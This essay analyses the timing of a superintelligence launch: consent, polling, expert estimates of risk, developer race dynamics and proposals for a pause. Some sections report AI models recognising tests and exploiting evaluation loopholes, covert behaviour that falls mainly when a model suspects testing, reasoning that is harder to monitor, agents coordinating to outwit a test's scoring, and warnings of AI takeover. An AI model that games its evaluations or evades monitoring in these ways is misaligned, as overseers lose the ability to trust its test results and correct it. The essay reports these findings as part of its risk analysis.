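Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, who would refuse. Häggström objects that the head of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

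Häggström doesn't think everyone has to agree to a launch. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can say no. If everyone on Earth could do the same, one refusal would stop a launch, and the same rule would stop most large engineering projects. Philosophers have discussed this problem in relation to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect nearly everyone. Häggström cites Sven Ove Hansson's view that a weaker rule shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals couldn't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 essay on Bostrom's paper, he says that the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

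Häggström also thinks Bostrom's calculation ignores what people want. It adds up their future well-being, but many people also care about what happens to others, including people who aren't born yet. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. A defender of the models might reply that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and a kind he does not favour when it means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

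Bostrom lists reasons why people's stated wishes might differ from his results. They may have different beliefs about the risk, misunderstand their own interests, or care about a grandchild. An adviser can correct a misunderstanding, but a grandmother who would rather wait for her grandchild's sake isn't confused, and her own life expectancy doesn't determine what she should want. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out within families, since young people love their parents and grandparents too. That seems plausible, but nothing similar cancels out a wish for humanity to survive.

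He answered a related complaint from a reader of the forum version. In the surgery comparison, he said, the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the trade-offs can help them. Similarly, one can study how different choices about AI would affect people without saying who should choose.

The paper can fairly be defended on the grounds that estimating a risk doesn't claim a right to impose it, just as a doctor who estimates a patient's odds doesn't claim a right to operate. But a heart patient who dislikes the odds can refuse surgery, while nobody could opt out of the risk from an AI launch.

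Having many patients also makes the analysis less neutral. At a 50% risk and with 3% discounting, launching is better than never launching for the person with 5 years left, but worse for the 20-year-old. To say what is best for people now alive, Bostrom has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and those people would also have to agree on how to do that.

A vote could contradict his totals even if all the voters considered only their own life expectancy. In the world with two kinds of people, an immediate launch gives the most years in total if 17% have 5 years left, but the other 83% would vote to wait. (Real elections would also leave out children, who have the most to lose.)

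A decision to wait binds everyone too. The person with 5 years left would probably die because other people had voted for a delay, and Häggström doesn't ask for that person's consent. The usual defence is that we need people's permission to endanger them, but we don't need someone's permission to refuse a rescue that would endanger others. For example, a patient who will die without a new kidney can't take one from an unwilling donor. I expect most people would accept this defence if the risk to others were 20%. If it were one in a million, the majority would find it much harder to justify its refusal to the people who were dying.

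### Risks we accept without asking everyone

People endanger one another every day without asking for consent. Driving, for example, slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, but hardly anyone thinks every pedestrian should have a veto. Häggström accepts this, and says there must be some extinction risk so small that nobody should object to it. He is less sure how small it must be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he doesn't reject such a risk on that basis alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

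The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest extinction risk they would accept from continued AI development. He put his own at 2% in 2023, partly because he hopes AI will protect people from other dangers. Häggström won't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk. He warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because a 2% risk per release would make extinction more likely than not after 35 releases.

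Regulators set much lower limits. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that when an activity endangers the public for the wider good of society, a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 is intolerable. A 1% risk from a single launch is 100 times that yearly limit.

Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk they haven't individually consented to is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic more or less meets this test. Other people's driving endangers you, but you can drive too, and even if you don't, lorries bring your food and an ambulance can reach you.

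Whether a launch would benefit everyone depends on the risk and on who gets the medicine. The person with 5 years left would benefit at almost any risk, provided they were treated in time. The 20-year-old with a 3% discount rate would benefit only if the risk were below about 15%, and even then waiting might be better.

Fairness is harder to achieve with an AI launch than with ordinary public risks such as driving. Drivers carry insurance, courts award damages, and voters can demand lower speed limits when too many people die. If a launch killed everyone, nobody could compensate the victims or change the rules, so agreement beforehand matters more. The developers might also win profits and glory that the rest of us wouldn't share.

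### What do people say they would accept?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% of adults chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". In an AP-NORC poll in the autumn, 64% said "too fast" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

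Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends a lot on the alternative. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. One option was to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

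In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Many supporters might have preferred mandatory standards if the question had offered them.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of US adults wanted slow, heavily regulated AI development. It also found that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is "proven to be safe", while 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for restrictions of this kind, though its results fit Pew's. But supporters of a pause may not have thought about the people who would die during it.

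The wording can also inflate support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so this figure is probably somewhat high. The view isn't new, however. In 2023, 63% of voters in a survey of 1,118 Americans wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

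If people thought only about their own life expectancy, the young should be more worried than the old, and some polls find that they are. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. YouGov found in 2023 that 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 29% of those 65 and older.

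The AI Policy Institute found the opposite pattern for AI in general. Of voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Most of these questions also cover worries about jobs, personal relationships and other things, so the answers don't show whether old people would take Bostrom's gamble, though a third of the people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of human extinction from AI.

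A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026 came closest to asking about the trade-off. Most of them thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it completely, but they did want it to slow down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). None of these polls seems to have asked how much extinction risk people would accept in return for cures or a longer life, so Häggström's guess that most people would find the offer absurd is still untested. The polls also cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the people whose consent he wants.

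## How well are the probabilities known?

People who know how much risk they would accept still have to find out how large the risk is. Bostrom leaves that open. Applying his models requires estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the rate of safety progress, the gain in lifespan and, if future generations count, the background risk of extinction. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

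### What do AI researchers expect?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts, a research group that has run the survey since 2016, published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of today's systems existed.

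The group wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. Across three versions of the question, 51% of those who answered, or about 760 people, put the risk at 10% or more. The roughly 18,000 researchers who didn't reply may hold different views.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives evidence that worried people didn't produce the 2023 survey's result by replying more often. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. But the matching medians also suggest that the answers depend little on special knowledge.

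The wording of questions can also change the answers a lot. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain.

The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less. Some of them give higher estimates, though for different time frames and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates of about 50% with no time limit from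 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave answers of about 10% to AI Impacts' question. The models learned from much the same text, so their answers are not independent. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

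### Ten per cent of what?

Bostrom's formulas use the probability of catastrophe if somebody launches superintelligence, while AI Impacts asked about the risk overall. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of disaster if they do, would answer 10%, which is too low for the formulas. But the survey figure also includes disempowerment, which might leave people alive, so it may be too high as an estimate of deaths.

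The median can also mislead. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 91%, and we have no idea which of them is right. The median is 1%, but we should use the mean, 10%. For Bostrom's purposes, the researchers' mean of 18% is therefore a better starting point than their median of 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a question closer to Bostrom's. Its panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimate as 10% by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and 2% if progress is slow. Such a catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to everyone, so the 10% estimate implies an expected share of deaths between 1%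 and 10%.

| Group | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 10% |
| The same panel, slow AI progress | The same | Median 2% |
| "Concerned" experts in a debate study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
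| "Skeptical" forecasters in the same study | The same | 0.12% |

The last two rows come from *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, for which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Identifying the best experts wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because each is unsure too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

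If people underestimate the probability of catastrophe, they will launch too early, and if they overestimate it, they will wait too long and people whom a launch would have saved will die.

### Is safety work lowering the risk?

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe, and recent evidence is mixed. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems that do research themselves could mitigate alignment failures, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In September, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Developers check for plans to deceive them by reading the text in which a model works through a task, so this safeguard is now weaker.

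Neither result gives a yearly rate. Researchers can mitigate only the failures they have found. If those failures account for half of the risk and researchers eliminate 90% of that half, the total risk falls by 45%, but if they account for a tenth, the same work reduces it by only 9%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The risk added by poor monitoring likewise depends on how often models do something harmful that monitoring should catch, and on whether another safeguard would catch it. Developers also keep building stronger systems, so next year's model might be more dangerous even if safety work makes this year's safer.

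Experts expect precautions to help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, only five stayed above 10%. But this count doesn't show how much each probability fell, because a drop from 11% to 9% counts the same as a drop from 60% to 1%. Most such catastrophes would also be far smaller than extinction.

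We may also learn little about superintelligence from progress on today's models. According to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger says the risk from current models is low, but that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and aren't clearly on track to solve the problem.

The survey median's rise from 5% to 10% over a year means that the news was worse than expected or that different people answered. It does not show that progress was negative, because an estimate of the total risk should already allow for the safety work people expect.

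Uncertainty about how fast safety work lowers the risk can change the best launch date, even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and safety work is equally likely to lower it by 20% a year or not at all. If the rate were known to be 10% a year, the average of the two, the best delay in Bostrom's first timing model would be 9.4 years. But if people must set a date without knowing whether safety work helps, the best delay is 5.5 years, and the average risk at launch is 32% instead of 18.6%. The delay is shorter because, after several years, most of the remaining danger is in the case where further waiting won't help. If people could find out at the start, they would launch immediately if safety work didn't help and wait 7.3 years if it did.

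### Can people trust a system that passes its tests?

Bostrom assumes in his testing model that a system can't recognise a test. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

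In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, trained the model o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to mention that it might be in a test, and it acted covertly less often when it mentioned this. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

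METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

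Passing a test can be much less reassuring if even a few systems recognise tests. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a system is dangerous, and each independent test catches 90% of dangerous systems. After one pass, the chance that the system is dangerous is 6%, and after three it is below 0.1%. Now suppose that 30% of dangerous systems recognise every test and always pass. After one pass, the chance of danger is still 20%, and further passes can't bring it below about 17%. Developers who ignore this possibility will launch too early. To do better, they need tests that a system can't recognise, or ways to inspect how it works inside.

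### Would people really live for 1,400 years?

Bostrom extrapolated the 1,400-year life expectancy from young adults' death rates rather than forecasting it from biology. The longest life on record is 122 years. Olshansky and colleagues concluded in 2024 that unless medicine can markedly slow ageing, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 this century, even in the longest-lived countries.

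Bostrom expects superintelligence to meet that condition. A 2018 study found that the death rate of naked mole-rats, which are also mammals, doesn't rise with age, which is some evidence that biology allows it. But this doesn't show that doctors could do the same for people who are already old.

Amodei's hopes are more modest. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests that powerful AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years within five to ten years. He adds that this might give people time to benefit from further advances and live as long as they want, though there is no guarantee that biology permits it.

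He also thinks clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs have small effects, and points out that regulators approved Covid vaccines within months. A treatment as good as Bostrom imagines would be easy to spot. Of 1,000 Americans aged 80, about 50 normally die within a year. If their risk fell to 0.07%, fewer than one would die on average. A one-year trial could show the benefit, but not whether it would last 100 years, let alone 1,400.

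The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect far less. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, their median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress, compared with 79 today. Many of them thought poverty and weak health systems would keep people from benefiting, whatever AI discovered.

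Forecasters are just as doubtful about Bostrom's assumption that life could become twice as good. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide now rate their lives at 5.44 on average. The median forecasts for 2040 are mostly 5.5 to 5.6, and none is above 6.1. Even if the scale measured the value of life directly, 6.1 would be only 12% better than today's average. In Bostrom's simplest model with 3% discounting, the highest acceptable risk would then be 50% instead of 72%.

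### How dangerous is the world without superintelligence?

Natural disasters are unlikely to cause human extinction soon. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used humanity's survival for about 200,000 years to calculate that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. There is no comparable survival record for engineered pandemics, and the record for nuclear weapons covers only about 80 years.

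Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than 10% of people by 2100. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves about 5% for everything else, or roughly 0.07% a year, though subtracting medians is only a rough guide. Most catastrophes of that size wouldn't cause extinction, so the 0.1% yearly extinction risk in our earlier examples may be too high.

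If the background risk has been overestimated, people who care about humanity's survival should wait longer. In the case where the best delay for humanity was 29 years, a background risk of 0.01% would raise it to 51 years. The overestimate hardly matters to people who count only those now alive, because ordinary causes already kill 0.76% of people each year.

AI also makes it hard to say what counts as background risk. Some of the experts thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. For example, if terrorists used today's AI to design a virus, the experts might count the deaths under AI, though they belong to the background risk in Bostrom's comparison.

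### Are the numbers too uncertain to multiply?

Multiplying uncertain numbers can produce nearly useless answers. If the probability of catastrophe is between 0.12% and 50%, and life expectancy after a successful launch is between 50 and 1,400 years, launching could shorten the average person's life expectancy by 15 years or lengthen it by 1,358. Critics can reasonably say that averaging over such a range only adds false precision.

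AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that rushes AI is betting that the risk is small, and one that restricts it is betting that the benefits of speed are small, even if neither writes down a number. This is right, but it doesn't follow that expected value is the best way to use the guesses. Philosophers have proposed decision rules that don't need probabilities.

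The best-known rule for choosing without probabilities is *maximin*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of launching superintelligence is that everyone dies, or perhaps something worse than death. But without it, nuclear war could still kill everyone and governments could still impose a lasting tyranny, so maximin doesn't favor either path. It also ignores how likely the outcomes are, so a patient following it would refuse a life-saving operation if there were any chance of the surgeon causing lifelong agony.

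The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that people should use maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. AI may well meet the first and last conditions. But the second fails for someone with five years left to live, because the cautious option guarantees them very little and they care a great deal about what a launch might bring.

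*Precautionary principles* come in weaker and stronger forms. The UN's Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments shouldn't use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a good reason not to ignore AI risk until somebody proves it, but it doesn't establish how long a delay is worthwhile. A stronger version would forbid a launch until developers prove it safe, but nobody can prove that waiting is safe either.

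In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben considers an argument modelled on Pascal's case for believing in God. If AI might plausibly destroy humanity, and that would be an infinite loss, no finite benefit could justify building it. Leben replies that humanity might also die out because it lacked superintelligence, so the two infinite losses cancel out and the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter.

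But infinite losses don't cancel like that. If extinction has a 50% chance on one path and a 1% chance on the other, it would be absurd to treat the paths as equally dangerous just because both chances are plausible. Leben himself calls the objection to infinite utilities in Pascal's argument "extremely effective". Once we compare the two probabilities, the question is again which path is more likely to end in extinction.

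### What the collider dispute showed

Physicists have already faced a small, unmeasured chance of destroying the world. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new particle collider in 2000, some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. One team of physicists calculated from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 1 in 50 million, and found this reassuring.

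The physicist Adrian Kent objected in a 2004 paper that nobody had worked out what the bound meant. For six billion people, a chance of 1 in 50 million is 120 expected deaths, which few laboratories would accept for an experiment. To be consistent with the limits on radiation hazards, Kent calculated, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. (The experiment's defenders also had theoretical reasons to think that such a disaster was impossible.)

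Kent criticized physicists for not multiplying the probability of a collider catastrophe by the number of deaths it would cause. This is an argument about expected deaths, though people sometimes cite colliders as a case for precaution. His limit on acceptable risk was so low because the collider wouldn't save lives, so there was almost nothing to weigh against the deaths. AI might save a great many lives, which justifies a higher limit, but its risk is also much harder to bound. Cosmic rays have produced collisions like those in a collider for billions of years without destroying the Moon, but there is no similar evidence about the safety of superintelligence.

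The reliability of a very low estimate also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a safety argument contains a serious mistake, the argument can't establish that the risk is as low as one in a billion. The same caution applies to confident claims that AI is harmless.

### How much do we need to know?

*Break-even analysis* avoids some of these problems because it requires knowing only whether the risk is below a threshold. If launching is better than never launching at any risk below 97%, then it is better whether the true risk is 2% or 20%. We would need more precise estimates only if ours fell on both sides of the threshold.

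The same method works for timing. At a risk of 18%, with 1,400 years to gain and the actual death rate of 0.76%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. With Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5%, the threshold rises to two points. Researchers may find it easier to judge whether a year of work would lower the risk that much than to estimate how fast the risk will fall over the next twenty years.

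But each limit depends on the other inputs, which are uncertain too. The next table compares launching now with never launching, and varies only the life expectancy after a successful launch. It assumes a life expectancy of 40 years without a launch and the same quality of life in both cases.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Where it comes from | Highest acceptable risk | With 3% discounting |
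|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | The panel's 10-year gain | 20% | 9% |
| 120 years | Amodei's 150-year life, for someone aged 30 | 67% | 30% |
| 1,400 years | Bostrom's assumption | 97% | 44% |

At a risk of 25%, launching is better than never launching if people would live for 120 or 1,400 years, but not if they would live for 50. About a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey put the risk at 25% or more. With a life expectancy of 50 years and the actual death rate, waiting would also be better than launching now, even if safety work achieved nothing, because a year of ordinary life would be worth more than the small expected loss from the delay.

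The panel's 10-year gain is a median forecast, so it leaves out the small chance of a much larger gain. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 50. Without discounting, the average is 185 years and the limit is 78%. With 3% discounting, the limit falls to about 15%, below the researchers' average estimate of 18%. Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about whether to launch if one cares less about the distant future.

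## What happens when no one controls the timing?

So far, we have assumed that a single planner chooses the launch date. But several companies and at least two governments are pursuing advanced AI, and any of them could go ahead without the others' agreement. Rivalry between them can lead to an earlier launch than any of them wants. Bostrom acknowledges that his models treat timing as something that can be adjusted at will, although nobody has full control of it.

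### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers could each launch a superintelligence today, with a 20% risk of killing everyone. If both wait a year, safety work cuts the risk by a tenth, to 18%, the same yearly progress as in many of our earlier examples. Let the total benefit of a successful launch be 1. Developers who launch at the same time share it equally, but one that launches early and alone gets 80% and leaves its rival 20%.

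If both developers wait, the launch has an 82% chance of success and each gets half, so each can expect 0.41. If both launch now, the chance of success is 80% and each can expect 0.40. If only one launches now, it has an 80% chance of getting an 80% share, so it can expect 0.64, while the one that waits can expect 0.16.

| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 0.41, B gets 0.41 | A gets 0.16, B gets 0.64 |
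| A launches now | A gets 0.64, B gets 0.16 | A gets 0.40, B gets 0.40 |

A does better by launching whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 0.64 by launching and 0.41 by waiting, and if B launches, A gets 0.40 by launching and 0.16 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both launch and get 0.40, although each would have preferred that both wait and get 0.41. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer loses only 0.01, but two percentage points of risk to 8.2 billion people amount to 164 million expected deaths, compared with at most 62 million deaths from ordinary causes during the year of waiting.

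More productive safety work wouldn't solve the problem. Even if a year of it removed the danger completely, a developer whose rival was waiting could expect 0.64 from launching and only 0.50 from waiting too. Shrinking the early launcher's share would help more. If that share were 51% instead of 80%, launching alone would bring 0.408, slightly less than waiting together. Developers who trusted each other would then wait, but one that expected its rival to launch would still launch.

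Extra competitors make waiting harder. If five developers all wait, each can expect only 0.164, while a developer that launches early alone and takes 80% can still expect 0.64.

Suppose the two developers also care about humanity's survival, whoever wins. A developer that launches alone gains 0.23 of the prize and lowers the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it will hold back only if it values survival at more than 11.5 times the prize. If its rival is about to launch anyway, holding back doesn't improve the chance of survival, so the developer will launch however much it values survival.

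A government could change these incentives with a fine. If every early launcher had to pay more than 30% of the prize after a successful launch, a company would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 60%. But the government would be trying to collect the fine from a company that controlled a superintelligence, so it would do better to stop the launch before it happens.

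### Why would anyone build a system they think is dangerous?

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains that people may use a system even if they know it could cause extinction. In one example, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. They believe that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and they don't want that to happen. But hiring one AI lawyer adds very little to the problem, and they aren't willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid it.

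In another example, someone has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. They think there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would set their career back by more than that, so they deploy the model.

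Most of the expected harm falls on people other than the decision-maker. A 40-year-old executive who expects to live another 40 years loses less than five months of life expectancy by taking a 1% risk of killing everyone, while the same decision means 82 million expected deaths among the rest of humanity. If the executive shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine, they may expect to gain centuries of life.

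AI Impacts also argues that people tend to care less about disasters that are decades away. This reason is weaker now that some developers expect serious danger soon. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. But the coordination problem remains, because people who believe that others will deploy dangerous systems anyway see little point in refusing to do so themselves.

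Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This could well spread precautions that require little sacrifice. But in our game, the reward for waiting would have to be worth about a quarter of the whole prize to make it the better choice. A hiring advantage is unlikely to be worth that much.

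The strategy also works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He finds even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the first race does not make up for the second.

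Companies may find it easier to cooperate over today's models than over superintelligence. They release new models every few months, so if one company breaks an agreement, the others can stop cooperating at the next release. After one company launches a superintelligence, the others may not get another chance to respond this way.

### Three ways to pause

Bostrom distinguishes between a leading developer that uses up its lead, a government that imposes a moratorium, and countries that agree on a ban.

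Bostrom finds a pause by the leader relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for more safety work is very strong, the competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps with encouragement from the government. A developer that is four months ahead can wait for three and still launch first, so the temptation in our game disappears for those three months. If safety work speeds up as much as he expects once AGI exists, even a 3.6-month pause would lower a 20% risk to 14%.

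However, the leader has to know how far ahead it is, and Bostrom says it is currently unclear who is in front. A developer that thinks it has a four-month lead, but has only two, could end up with 0.16 instead of 0.64.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it can also go wrong in more ways. Developers might move to another country or work in secret. If the rules exempt national security, work could shift from companies to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power. Bostrom also worries about regulation that produces paperwork instead of safety. Governments could instead allow a launch once a system meets set standards, but he doubts they could write sensible criteria precisely enough.

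Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause. If the computing power available for training doubled every year (a made-up rate), developers could suddenly train a model with eight times as much after a three-year pause. People would have had no chance to learn from the weaker models in between. In a more extreme case, chips improve so much that people can run dangerous models on home computers, where nobody can regulate them.

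An international ban could prevent work from moving to other countries or armies if everyone joined and inspectors could check compliance. But with no country left to continue the work, the ban would be more likely to become permanent. With weaker enforcement, the least cooperative governments would carry on, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. Bostrom also suggests a more limited measure, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors verify that their biggest data centres are idle.

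He thinks even campaigning for a pause could backfire. If people pause too early and learn little, they may refuse to pause when it matters. If nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, those who warned of one lose credibility. He acknowledges that a failed campaign might still bring more money for safety research.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so a long list doesn't show that a pause would probably fail. Some of the failures also can't happen together. For example, a pause that merely moves the work to other countries can't also prevent superintelligence forever.

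### What supporters of a pause reply

The AI Futures Project's plan begins with a pause that the United States can reverse. Lifland wants American developers to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the US tried to slow China down.

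In our game, the US would wait first and then respond to what China does. If the pause failed, the US would lose part of its lead, but it wouldn't have to keep waiting while China launched. This is a good answer to the objection that a pause hands victory to the other side, as long as the US can tell whether China is continuing in secret.

Supporters can prevent a sudden jump by stopping research into better algorithms as well as training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban and Lifland's pause would both do this. However, inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a few people working out a better algorithm, so a broader ban would need more intrusive enforcement. This again raises Bostrom's worry about a powerful system of control.

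Some proposed bans come with conditions for ending them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Lifland would hold back existentially dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. These conditions make the bans temporary in principle, but scientists might disagree for decades.

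Other supporters want a permanent ban, which Bostrom fears as a side effect of a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar to impose one.

Supporters also disagree about timing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine of insight", so he thinks researchers could make good use of extra time.

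Developers could use test results to decide when to stop. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause the relevant work and tell the others, who would pause too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. A developer could then report a dangerous result without falling behind its rivals. But it would still have a reason to make its tests easy to pass, so outsiders would need to check them.

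### What developers did in 2026

In July, AI company employees asked the US government in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

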